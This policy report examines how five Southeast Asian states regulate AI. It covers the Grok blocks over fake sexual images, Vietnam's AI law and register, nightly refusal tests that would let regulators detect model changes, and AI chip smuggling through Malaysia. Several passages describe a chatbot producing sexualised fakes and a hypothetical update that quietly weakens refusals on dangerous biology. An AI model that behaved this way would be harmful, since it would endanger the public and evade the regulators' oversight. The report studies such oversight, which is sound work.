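The Online Safety Act 2025 took effect on the same day. It requires licensed services to reduce users' exposure to harmful content, protect children and provide a way to report problems, with penalties of up to 10 million ringgit (more than $2 million). Malaysia blocked Grok ten days later, but the notices it had sent to X cited section 233 of an older communications law, which bans obscene and grossly offensive content. Because the new Act's duties fall on licensed providers, they may not apply to a platform below the threshold. They also may not apply to a stand-alone chatbot, even one with 10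 million Malaysian users, because it is neither a social network nor a messaging service.

Neither law has yet led to a publicly reported fine on a large platform. In June 2025 Malaysia's commission instead sued Telegram and won a temporary order against two of its channels. The communications minister cited that case as a precedent when he discussed suing over Grok.

Indonesia offers one of the few examples of a foreign platform paying a fine. In 2025 its ministry fined X about 78 million rupiah ($4,700) for failing to remove pornographic content. According to the ministry, X paid in December, after a third warning. A few hours of legal work could cost a company of X's size more than the fine, so the threat of losing the Indonesian market must have mattered far more.

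### The Philippines blocks first and checks later

Philippine agencies used blocking more and more freely during 2026. In March, during a campaign against illegal gambling, they mistakenly blocked Tumblr, one of the world's best-known blogging sites. *Tumblr blackout in PH caused by system error* (Licsi, 2026) reports that an automated detection system had flagged it along with 17 other legitimate domains. Users noticed the block on 10 March, and Interaksyon's *We are so back!* (2026) reports that access was back by the 13th. It seems nobody had checked the list closely enough to notice Tumblr. The system is a bad model for detecting prohibited AI services, which are much harder to recognise.

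In June the CICC temporarily banned the mobile game GoreBox after a school shooting, because police found that one of the student suspects played it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center issued temporary ban against GoreBox*. In September, while investigating the role of online communities in school shootings, the CICC gave the discussion platforms Discord and Reddit 24 hours to set up local offices. Interaksyon's *How will we work?* (2026) reports that Reddit agreed, while Discord offered a briefing on its safety measures for teenagers. On 23 September, customers of two internet providers, including remote workers who used Discord to talk to clients, lost access to it. The government lifted the block the next day, after talks.

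The speed came partly from skipping legal steps. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down the part of the Cybercrime Prevention Act that let the justice department block data without a warrant. A law firm argues in *CICC has no power to block websites under Cybercrime Law* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) that blocking a whole site or app is presumptively unconstitutional. On 1 October, five technology professionals and digital rights advocates asked the Supreme Court to invalidate the Discord block and prohibit similar ones, according to *SC asked to curb DICT, CICC, NTC powers to block online platforms* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026). If they win, the agencies could lose their fastest tool. The Grok block would be vulnerable to the same argument because the government imposed it under the same Act.

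### What a lifted block proves

| Service and state | Measure | What the government obtained | Lifted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, Indonesia | Suspension, 3 October 2025 | Livestream data | 1 day |
| Discord, Philippines | Block, 23 September 2026 | Talks | 1 day |
| Grok, Philippines | Block, 16 January 2026 | A promise to remove features | 5 days |
| Grok, Malaysia | Block, 11 January 2026 | X's confirmation of new safeguards | 12 days |
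| Grok, Indonesia | Block, 10 January 2026 | A letter listing safeguards | 22 days |

TikTok was the only case in which the government received something it could check on the spot, since officials could open the files and see whether the data was there. With Grok, all three governments received promises about how the model would behave in future, and none has published a test of whether the model has behaved as promised. These cases show that companies obeyed orders, but not that the orders changed behaviour.

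To block a service, a government needs control over local networks and a visible harm to justify the block. All five governments control their local networks. Fake nudes of real people were a visible harm because victims and journalists found the evidence and published it. If a model became better at helping someone make a pathogen without anyone noticing, there would be no such evidence, so a government would have no reason to act until it was too late.

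To check a platform continuously, a regulator needs accounts that the company cannot recognise and treat differently, notice of each new model version, a fixed set of test requests, and staff who can judge the answers. Indonesia's ministry accepted this task in principle. According to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*, it said it would verify and continuously test the steps X claimed to have taken.

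For Grok's images this would be affordable. Suppose the safeguards fail once in every 1,000 attempts, and the ministry wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The number of attempts it needs is:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) = about 3,000

At a minute per request, the test would take 50 hours, so two officials could repeat it every week. If the ministry has not run it, the workload is not a good reason. The estimate is optimistic, though, because people who want such images try different wordings until one works, and a fixed list of requests would miss many of these.

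Testing for dangerous knowledge would take far more work. If a biologist needed half an hour to judge each answer, 3,000 answers would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. By then the company might have replaced the model several times. Countries that cannot do this themselves could use the results of a foreign testing institute, if the model on sale in Jakarta is the one the institute tested. A local official could check this by asking the model a few questions that different versions answer differently.

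### Protecting the public or controlling speech

Governments describe the blocks as protection. Newsbytes.PH's *CICC invokes ‘parens patriae’ doctrine to justify Discord ban* (2026) reports that Philippine officials defended the block on Discord by invoking *parens patriae*, the doctrine that the state must protect those who cannot protect themselves, and called this an obligation, not just a right. Trajano argues that the Grok blocks likewise rested on digital safety, rights protection and platform accountability, not religious conservatism, since other conservative societies did not act. The three governments had blocked pornography, gambling or illegal sales before, so they already had the legal and technical means. The Grok cases fit this account well, because fake sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere and each government restored the service after the company promised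 to deal with them.

Governments have also used these powers against political content. In 2015 Malaysia blocked Sarawak Report, a website that had published documents on the looting of the state fund 1MDB, and unblocked it only after the ruling coalition lost the 2018 election. In 2020 Reuters reported that Vietnam's state telecoms companies had taken Facebook's local servers offline for about seven weeks, until Facebook agreed to remove more "anti-state" posts. Human Rights Watch urged Indonesia to suspend its 2020 registration rule and, in 2024, called on Vietnam to repeal the decree that sets its 24-hour takedown deadline.

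The Philippine telecommunications regulator, which blocked Grok within a day, also blocked a list of websites in June 2022 at the request of the national security adviser. One was the independent news outlet Bulatlat, which learned of the block from readers who couldn't open the site and obtained a copy of the order days later, according to Global Voices' *Red-tagged independent media blocked in Philippine internet back online* (2022). Bulatlat sued on 8 July, and its site was back online by September. The case ended on 18 November 2025, more than three years after it was filed, when a Quezon City court dismissed it on procedural grounds. The court therefore never decided whether the order was lawful, as Qurium's *Statement on the November 18, 2025 Court Decision in Quezon City* notes.

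A single order can have both motives. The Vietnamese document about Telegram cited fraud, drug dealing and large groups spreading anti-government material. Indonesia gave gambling as its reason for wanting TikTok's data, but the data covered days when many Indonesians were livestreaming protests against the government. Officials could learn little about individual protesters from traffic and gift totals, but they could ask for names next.

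A state's count of blocked AI services is hard to interpret. If Vietnam reported that it had blocked three unsafe chatbots, an international body could not tell whether the chatbots had helped users write malware or had answered questions about the Communist Party. The body would need the text of each order, the test that the model failed, and a record that the provider had a chance to reply. Malaysia's file on Grok, with its dated notices and its reasons for rejecting X's answers, comes closest, but it contains no published test.

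## Checking which AI systems are in use

The three governments that blocked Grok acted after its images were circulating. To stop a dangerous system earlier, a host state would need to know which AI systems are in use on its territory and whether each one meets the agreed conditions. By late 2026, only Vietnam had a law that could produce a list with this information, and the list will mostly contain what companies declare about their own products. The other four states had bills, drafts or guidance for particular industries.

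### What Vietnam's law covers

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (National Assembly, 2025) took effect on 1 March 2026. It applies to foreign as well as Vietnamese organisations, but not to AI that serves only national defence, security or cryptography. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads enforcement.

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that offers a system under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work. If a Hanoi bank buys a credit-scoring tool from an American firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The provider assigns its system to one of three risk classes.

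| Class | What belongs in it | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Systems on a list issued by the prime minister | Notice to the ministry and a conformity assessment | Regular inspections |
| Medium | Systems that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or its output | Notice to the ministry | Reports, sample tests or independent assessments |
| Low | Everything else | Nothing compulsory | Checks after an incident or complaint |

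Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems, the prime minister's Decision 33, took effect on 15 August 2026 and covers six sectors, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Transport has 31 categories, including highly autonomous driving and traffic signalling. The banking entries are systems that approve credit or carry out electronic transactions by themselves. Other entries cover systems that score students, decide on benefits for ethnic minorities, or carry out large-scale biometric identification in some civil court cases.

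The only healthcare entries on the list are surgical robots and AI-assisted surgical systems. Software that recommends drug doses, like the faulty system in the Cebu example, is apparently not on the list, so its provider would not need an assessment however many patients depended on it.

Many entries apply only if the AI's output is the sole basis for a decision, with no meaningful human review. A bank could therefore escape the high-risk duties by having an employee approve each loan. If that employee approves 400 loans in an eight-hour day, each loan gets an average of 72 seconds. To judge whether the review was meaningful, an inspector would need the approval times and a record of how often staff overruled the software.

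### A register of what companies declare

Providers notify the ministry through an online portal that opened on 28 August 2026, six months after the law took effect, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), a report in the government's online newspaper. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) notes that in early June the ministry had not announced any other way to file a notice. A company launching a medium-risk chatbot that month had to notify the ministry but had no clear way to do so.

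The provider prepares a file on the system's purpose, users, main input data and risk controls, then declares the system's class. The portal automatically issues an identification code and a confirmation. The ministry also offers an online classification tool, but according to Index.vn, using it is voluntary and adds no approval step. Automatic registration lets a small staff handle thousands of notices, but a code shows only that the provider filled in a form.

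The ministry can check afterwards by demanding technical files, activity logs and training data during an inspection. A company explaining its system need not reveal source code, detailed algorithms or model parameters, but logs would probably be more useful to most inspectors because they record what the system told people.

A register cannot show who failed to register, but the ministry could estimate the gap with a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch two samples and see how many fish turn up in both. The second sample could come from the assessments of data transfers abroad that companies file with the police ministry. Suppose the register holds 400 foreign AI systems, the police filings mention 250 that ought to be on it, and 100 appear in both:

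400 × 250 ÷ 100 = 1,000

That would mean about 1,000 foreign systems were in use and the register held 40% of them. The true share would probably be lower, because companies that obey one filing rule are more likely to obey the other, which inflates the overlap. An international body could ask for this percentage along with the register.

### Assessors, deadlines and fines

A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. For some systems on the list, an approved outside body must certify this before launch. Providers of the others may do the assessment themselves. After a significant change, they must repeat it.

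The ministry therefore needs assessors as well as rules. *Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, an undated guide from The Shiv, listed the approved bodies and the certification procedure as missing, and in June 2026 Tilleke & Gibbins were still waiting for guidance on assessment methods. Most listed systems must comply by 1 March 2027. If 60 of them needed a certificate and each took one team four weeks, a team starting in early December could finish three before the deadline, so Vietnam would need 20 teams. With fewer, the ministry would have to shut down systems still waiting for assessment or let them run past the deadline.

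Foreign assessments could fill part of the gap, since the law encourages countries to recognise each other's results. A foreign institute's certificate would be better than a self-assessment that nobody reads, though it would not show how well a system reads Vietnamese loan files.

Healthcare, education and finance systems that were in use before 15 August 2026 have until 1 September 2027 to comply. Kashyap (2026) recounts in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* that, two days before the law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, requested an 18-month moratorium for everyone. Counted from 1 March 2026, the moratorium would also have ended on 1 September 2027. It would have given most existing systems six more months and let new ones launch without the law's duties in the meantime. The association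 was right about timing, because the detailed rules, the high-risk list and the portal all came after the law had taken effect.

Foreign providers of high-risk systems must also keep a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system needs outside certification, they must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. The ministry would then have a contact for an American credit-scoring tool, but not necessarily for a general chatbot. Tilleke & Gibbins say the implementing rules do not make clear how the representative requirement applies to cross-border services.

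As far as public reports show, the government had not issued a scale of fines for the AI law by early December. One of two related decrees from November sets fines of up to 200 million dong (about $7,500) for organisations in the digital technology industry (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số*, 2026). It applies from 22 December (Báo Văn Hóa, *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số*, 2026). But the AI law repealed the AI chapter of the digital technology industry law, so the decree probably applies to AI companies only for general matters, such as failing to supply data to an industry database.

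The other decree covers science and technology, including breaches of the rules for supervised trials (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026)). It might apply to a company that breaks the terms of an AI trial, because these trials follow the science and technology law.

The Ministry of Science and Technology therefore has duties to enforce but no schedule of fines, roughly as the police ministry did with personal data from 2023 to August 2026. It can still require a provider to reclassify a system or suspend one that could cause serious damage. It must publish its inspection findings and penalties, so anyone can look for the first case. The law also commits the state to promoting AI through public purchasing, tax incentives and a development fund. A ministry that hopes to attract an AI company may hesitate to suspend its product. Liu finds the same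 mixture of control and promotion in the Thai and Malaysian proposals, according to the abstract that Solum reproduces.

### The model underneath

Nam Dương explains in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, published in the newspaper Lao Động, that Vietnam's classification rules apply to AI systems and not to the models inside them. A model counts only as a component of a particular system. The law mentions general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and similar tools, only as something the state intends to develop.

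A developer that publishes a model's files for download therefore has nothing to classify. If a company in Da Nang builds a legal-advice app on the model, the company becomes the provider and must classify the app, though it may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model.

One model could also fall into all three classes, depending on its use. A school tool that used it to write lessons from uncontrolled sources would be high-risk, a customer-service bot built on it would probably be medium-risk, and a tool that staff use to tidy up office documents would be low-risk. Classifying by use makes sense for errors whose harm depends on use, since a wrong loan decision does more harm than a clumsy memo. It works badly for the most dangerous capabilities, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so through any app that passes the user's question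 to it.

Suppose an international rule barred every product built on a model that had failed a safety test. Vietnam's register would show the ministry what each product was for, but the required contents that Tilleke & Gibbins describe don't expressly include the model's name or version. Adding a field for this to the form would take little work. Companies would still be reporting the information themselves, but an inspector could check it against invoices from the model's supplier.

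### Bills and guidance in the other four states

Malaysia's digital minister told parliament on 5 October 2026 that the government would introduce an AI Governance Bill early in 2027. The minister described it as a framework that adds to each sector's existing laws. Even if parliament passes it quickly, the first penalties could be years away, since the five states mostly needed three to four years to start enforcing their data protection rules.

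Indonesia chose a lighter approach, with two presidential regulations on an AI roadmap and AI ethics that were awaiting President Prabowo's signature in September. They would not create a licensing system. In late October, Kashyap still listed both countries among those drafting their rules.

In 2025, Thailand published draft principles for an AI law that would let sector regulators decide which uses are high-risk. Health officials who know hospitals would review hospital software, for example, but each regulator would need its own AI staff. In the Philippines, members of Congress have filed several AI bills, including one to create a national AI commission. The country's privacy commission has issued guidance on how the Data Privacy Act applies to AI systems that use personal data.

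Banks are further ahead. Indonesia's financial regulator, OJK, has issued them guidance on AI governance, and the Bank of Thailand published risk management guidelines in 2025. Malaysia's central bank consulted on the subject that year. In August 2026 Vietnam's central bank proposed sorting banks' AI into three risk levels, according to Dân trí's *Ứng dụng AI trong ngân hàng sẽ được phân theo 3 mức* (2026). Guidance carries no fine of its own, but banks have reason to take it seriously because they depend on their regulators for their licences.

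### A chatbot changes overnight

Suppose a Californian company's chatbot has users in all five countries, and one bank in each country also uses it to answer customers' questions. The company replaces the model overnight but keeps the same name, address and price. The new model writes better Thai and Vietnamese, but it is also more willing to help with dangerous biology.

| State | Who might find out, and how | What they could demand |
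|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Science ministry, if the provider decides that the change affects the risk | An account of purpose and risk controls; logs and technical files in an inspection |
| Indonesia | Communication ministry, from users or the press | Data, under threat of suspending the service's registration |
| Malaysia | Communications commission, from complaints | Written answers and new safeguards, as with Grok |
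| Thailand | Data protection authority, if it asks for a company's records | Records of how the company handles personal data |
| Philippines | Privacy commission or the cybercrime centre, from complaints | Documents on personal data; a block if the centre acts |

In Vietnam, the provider must review its classification when a significant change materially alters the risk. But the provider would make that judgement itself, and it could reasonably argue that answering customers' questions in better Vietnamese is no riskier. The high-risk list doesn't include chatbots that help people with biology, so the dangerous change would not move the product into a higher class. The ministry would probably receive no notice, even though Vietnam has the most detailed law in the region.

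The Hanoi bank would be in a better position if it let the chatbot approve loans, because the system would then be high-risk. The provider would need a new conformity assessment after a significant change, and the bank would have to monitor the chatbot's performance. The bank would notice if the new model began rejecting good customers, but it would have no reason to ask the model about pathogens.

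Indonesia's registration rule identifies the company that runs a service but does not track model versions. Malaysian and Philippine officials would probably wait for a complaint before checking which AI system is in use.

Thailand's data protection authority presented a draft guide in July 2026 that would require companies to update their records of personal data processing whenever a system, purpose or contractor changed. If the final text covers a supplier's new model, the Thai bank would have to record the change, but the authority would still learn of it only by asking to see the records.

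Officials would most likely hear about the update from the company's announcement or from users who noticed that the chatbot had changed. One official could read the release notes of the ten most popular chatbots in a few minutes a day. The company might mention improvements in the chatbot's Thai, but it is unlikely to mention that the chatbot's refusals have become weaker.

A regulator could also look for changes directly, by sending the chatbot the same 200 forbidden requests every night and counting how many it refused. Suppose the old model refused 90% and the new one 80%. The standard error of the difference is:

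√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = about 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The drop is nearly three times the standard error, so the regulator would probably notice it the next morning. A fall from 90% to 87% would be within one night's noise. Comparing the week before with the week after would give 1,400 answers on each side and reduce the standard error to 1.2 points, enough to detect a three-point fall. None of the five states would need a new law or the company's permission to do this. The results would show officials only that something had changed, and they would need a legal power to demand an explanation.

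### Making the bank or hospital answer for the model

Kashyap proposes that regulators make the local institution that chose the system responsible. A bank in Jakarta has a licence, an office and assets in the country, while the developer may have none of these there. The bank would have to obtain the supplier's account of what the model is for, where it fails and which tests support those claims. It would then run its own tests, because results from English-language data don't show how a model reads Thai medical notes or Indonesian loan files.

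The contract would have to give the bank advance notice of model updates, prompt reports of incidents, help with inspections and the right to stop using the system. In the chatbot example, the supplier would tell all five banks before replacing the model, and a regulator could learn of the change by asking any of them. If a supplier refused these terms, the bank would have to test the system more, use it for fewer tasks or do without it.

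Singapore already supervises its banks in roughly this way. In 2024 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, reviewed how selected banks managed AI and published the good practices it expects. It can't fine a bank for departing from them, but it can consider them when it inspects the bank. Liu calls Singapore's reliance on general and sectoral laws an "adjacent-law model" and ties its success to technically capable regulators. The proposal's success elsewhere therefore depends on whether the central banks and health ministries of the five states have technically capable staff. The central banks probably have more such staff than the privacy offices do, but there is less reason to assume this of the health ministries.

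Vietnam's AI law adds a financial incentive. If a high-risk system causes damage, the deployer must compensate the victim even if it followed all the rules, except in a few cases such as force majeure. The deployer can recover the money from the provider only if the two have agreed to this, so a Vietnamese bank has good reason to insist on such a clause in its contract. A large bank might get one from an American supplier, but a provincial hospital would probably have to accept the standard terms and carry the risk itself.

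The proposal would also create a lot of duplicate work. Suppose 40 banks use the same chatbot, the supplier updates it monthly and each bank spends two working days on testing:

40 × 12 × 2 = 960 working days a year

That is about four full-time employees, which the banks could afford but clinics with one IT technician each could not. The regulator could run the common part of the test once for everyone and leave each institution to check its own use. Many hospitals in the region are public, so a health ministry would have to hold its own hospitals responsible.

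The proposal is still the most practical way for Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines to start, because their financial regulators can ask banks for lists of the AI systems they use without waiting for new laws. An international body could get a fairly reliable account of AI in banking this way within a year or two.

### People who use a chatbot at home

The arrangement fails when there is no institution between the supplier and the user. A student in Manila who opens the Californian chatbot in a browser is not using it through a local bank or hospital, so no local organisation has tested it for her, and no contract obliges the supplier to tell anyone in the Philippines about an update. The same problem arises when a bank employee pastes a customer's file into a personal chatbot account, though the bank could at least forbid this.

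Some foreign chatbots reach users through local companies. Mobile operators may bundle a subscription with a phone plan, and payment companies process monthly fees. A government could require these companies to deal only with chatbots on a national register, which would give foreign suppliers a commercial reason to register. But free services don't need a payment company, and people can run downloaded models without a supplier.

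This gap matters more for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones. Banks can catch mistaken loan decisions because they see the loans. But someone seeking help with a biological weapon is unlikely to ask a bank's customer-service chatbot, and the bank would not have tested it for that danger. The nightly test could at least cover the version people use at home, if a foreign testing institute supplied the biology questions and judged the answers.

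## Tracking AI chips and data centres

A server is hard to hide from anyone who visits the building, whereas a company can replace a chatbot's model without leaving any physical trace. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms and uses roughly 10 kilowatts of power.

Malaysia is the best place to test whether this makes chips easier to track than AI systems. It has 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and people in the industry estimate that about half of it serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Market surveys in 2025 put each of the other four states at a few hundred megawatts at most. Data centres accounted for 95.8 billion ringgit (about $23 billion) of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, or 43.9% of the total, up from 0.4% in 2021.

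### The American rules

The strictest chip rules that apply in Southeast Asia are US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, requires licences for many sales of advanced chips and for re-export, which means sending chips on from one foreign country to another.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is in Johor. Exporters began to doubt that this requirement still applied after May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing a broader scheme that had absorbed it. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that it did.

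A Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one over the internet. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Much of what Malaysian data centres did for Chinese customers was therefore probably legal.

The rule changed on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with a "significant volume" of computing power. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800:

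12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each

Those servers would use about one megawatt, less than a thousandth of Malaysia's capacity, so the threshold is low for a commercial data centre. It is still almost 50 times the sixteen H100s in the 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, and that an operator can cross it by taking on a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

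The November rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. BIS will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion", and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. This resembles the 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues to cut off chips to states that fail certification, except that one government both writes the standard and judges who has met it.

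### A server's path through Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 100 AI servers, installs them in a rented hall in Johor and rents them to a company in Shanghai. Two years later, the Malaysian company sells the servers abroad. The table shows which Malaysian agency would notice each step.

| Step | Malaysian agency that sees it | Record | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | None | The seller's order; an American licence application since November 2026 | Malaysia has no access to either |
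| Import | Customs | Declaration naming the importer, the goods and their value | Whether the goods contain AI chips |
| Installation | Investment agency, which approves the project | Project approval; the operator's own inventory | Number and owner of the chips |
| Remote use | None routinely | The tenant's contracts and logs | The government does not receive them |
| Move to another Malaysian building | None | The operator's own inventory | The government does not receive it |
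| Re-export | Trade ministry and customs | Permit application; export declaration | Anything sent under a false description |

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips. Importers still file a customs declaration, but the international tariff heading for computers covers office desktops as well as AI servers. The customs department therefore probably has the names of most companies that import AI servers, mixed in with the names of thousands that import ordinary computers.

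After import, the servers go into a building that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) has probably approved as a project. MIDA had approved 117 projects by November 2026, some in operation and others still under construction, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). Regulators can use the approvals to locate data centres, but not to find out which chips are installed there. The electricity company can measure a building's consumption, but that does little to distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers.

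The biggest gap is in remote use. Malaysian rules don't require data centres to disclose their end users, the companies that use the chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. If so, the data centre's owner, the chips' operator and their end user were three different companies in at least two countries.

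Nvidia collects some of this information. Teoh reports that the company requires its cloud partners to provide some details about their customers and to limit their Chinese business to 49% of services. That is more than the Malaysian government asks for, but Nvidia has no duty to share this information with Malaysia, and it earns money from the companies it is checking.

A sale to another company in Malaysia would also go unnoticed by the Malaysian government, because its permit applies only when chips cross the border. The American rule covers transfers within a country, so if the Johor company sold 30 of its servers to a firm in Penang, it might need permission from the US government but would not have to tell the Malaysian government.

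Much better records exist at the border. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for the export, transit or transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin. The trade ministry imposed this through a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which controls goods with possible military uses. Exporters have to tell the ministry where the chips are going and who will use them, but to catch a dishonest exporter, customs has to inspect the right shipment.

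### Two seizures at the airport

Customs officers have intercepted AI chip shipments at least twice. On 5 June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million). The paperwork described them as "computer components" and Malaysia as a transit stop on the way to another Asian country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The servers were in the airport's free trade zone and had no permit to leave.

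On 15 October, officers found 30 more servers there, worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million), this time declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June. Linking separate shipments takes some skill, so it is a better sign of investigative capacity than the inspection totals that Thailand's data protection authority publishes.

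If the state keeps the seized servers, their owners will lose about 103 million ringgit ($25 million), nearly 40 times all the fines under Thailand's data protection law combined. Officials did not have to prove who was behind the shipments before taking the goods.

It is less clear what happens to the people responsible. In each case, customs called in a Malaysian company that had helped with the shipment, but neither report mentions charges. The known prosecutions over chips that passed through Malaysia are in other countries. In August 2025, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with illegally sending chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore.

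Singapore has charged five people and six companies. Police received an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia and possibly further. Preliminary investigations showed that servers from the American makers Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore before being exported to Malaysia (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Police have also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million ($43 million) and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*).

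### Why 102 and 917 give no interception rate

The latest Singapore charges concern 917 servers that two companies allegedly acquired from a third in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Malaysian customs seized 102 servers in 2026. It is tempting to combine the two:

102 ÷ (102 + 917) = 10%

The one-in-ten ratio is not a meaningful estimate of the share of smuggled servers that Malaysia catches, mainly because its two numbers come from different periods. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that the two Singapore companies acquired the 917 servers between May 2024 and February 2025. Malaysia introduced its permit five months after the last purchase, so its customs officers had no permit rule to enforce when the companies bought the servers.

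The charges over the 917 servers are for acquiring the benefits of fraud, because police allege that the seller had obtained the servers through false statements. A court could convict without deciding where each server ended up, so the figure is not a count of smuggled goods. Even if every server went to China, they would represent a single trading chain, and nobody knows how many others there were.

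A server is also not a standard unit. The 72 servers from June were worth about 735,000 ringgit each and the 30 from October about 1.67 million each, so the October shipment was worth nearly as much as the June one with fewer than half the machines.

The interception rate is the share of smuggled servers that customs seizes in a given period, and it can't be calculated without the number that got through, which is missing. If 100 servers got through while customs seized 102, the rate would be about 50%. It would be about 9% if 1,000 got through and 1% if 10,000 did.

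Customs could estimate it by opening boxes at random as well as following its suspicions. Suppose 20,000 consignments of computer equipment pass through the airport in a year, and officers open 500 of them at random and find undeclared AI servers in two:

2 ÷ 500 × 20,000 = 80 illegal consignments a year

If ordinary inspections caught five consignments that year, the interception rate would be about 6%. But with only two finds, the true number of illegal consignments could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 290, which would put the rate between 2% and 50%. Opening 5,000 boxes, or about 20 per working day, would probably narrow the range to 4% to 10%. Malaysia could do this on its own, and an international body could reasonably ask for the result.

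Even if officials intercepted every smuggled server, they would still not know who uses most of the compute. The 102 seized servers would have used about one megawatt if they were similar to the H100 servers above. Industry estimates that about 700 megawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, and a company in Shanghai can use those machines remotely while they stay in Malaysia. Not all of that capacity is for AI, but the comparison suggests that regulators who want to know who trains large models would learn more from rental contracts than from airport inspections.

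### Four statements in five days

Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026, the suspicions were in the news again and Malaysian officials had to say what they knew.

| Date | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani | Speedmatrix is not under investigation, because there is no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority" |
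| 13 November | Trade ministry | It has not cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and is checking with customs whether chips were re-exported |
| 13 November | Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim | There has been no indication that Megaspeed moved chips out of Malaysia, and no formal request from Singapore or the United States |
| 14 November | Home minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail | Police have been investigating alleged chip diversion through Malaysia since April 2025 |

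The ministry issued its correction after making what it called verification visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant. According to Teoh, the ministry described these as regular monitoring that should not be taken to mean a company was cleared. That distinction is sensible, but it leaves open whether officials counted the servers and checked their serial numbers against invoices or only toured the building, which would establish much less.

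The home minister's account is the hardest to reconcile with the trade minister's. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026), he said the police were investigating under the Strategic Trade Act, the trade ministry was the lead agency, and the police had kept it informed. Customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications commission were also involved.

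All four statements could be true, because the police may have been investigating smuggling through Malaysia in general without treating Speedmatrix as a suspect. But the police opened their investigation because of American allegations, while the trade minister wanted credible evidence or a formal foreign request before investigating a particular company. An international body that asked Malaysia whether it was looking into chip diversion might have received different answers on 10 and 14 November.

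After 19 months, the police have not announced any findings. Lack of legal power explains part of this, because exporting chips before July 2025 may not have broken Malaysian law. The police may also lack the skills to trace money through several countries, which is harder than inspecting cargo, or the authorities may be reluctant to disturb an industry that accounts for more than two-fifths of approved investment. It is not possible to tell which from the public record. If the authorities took the freight company in the airport cases to court but not a large data centre tenant facing comparable evidence, that would point to reluctance.

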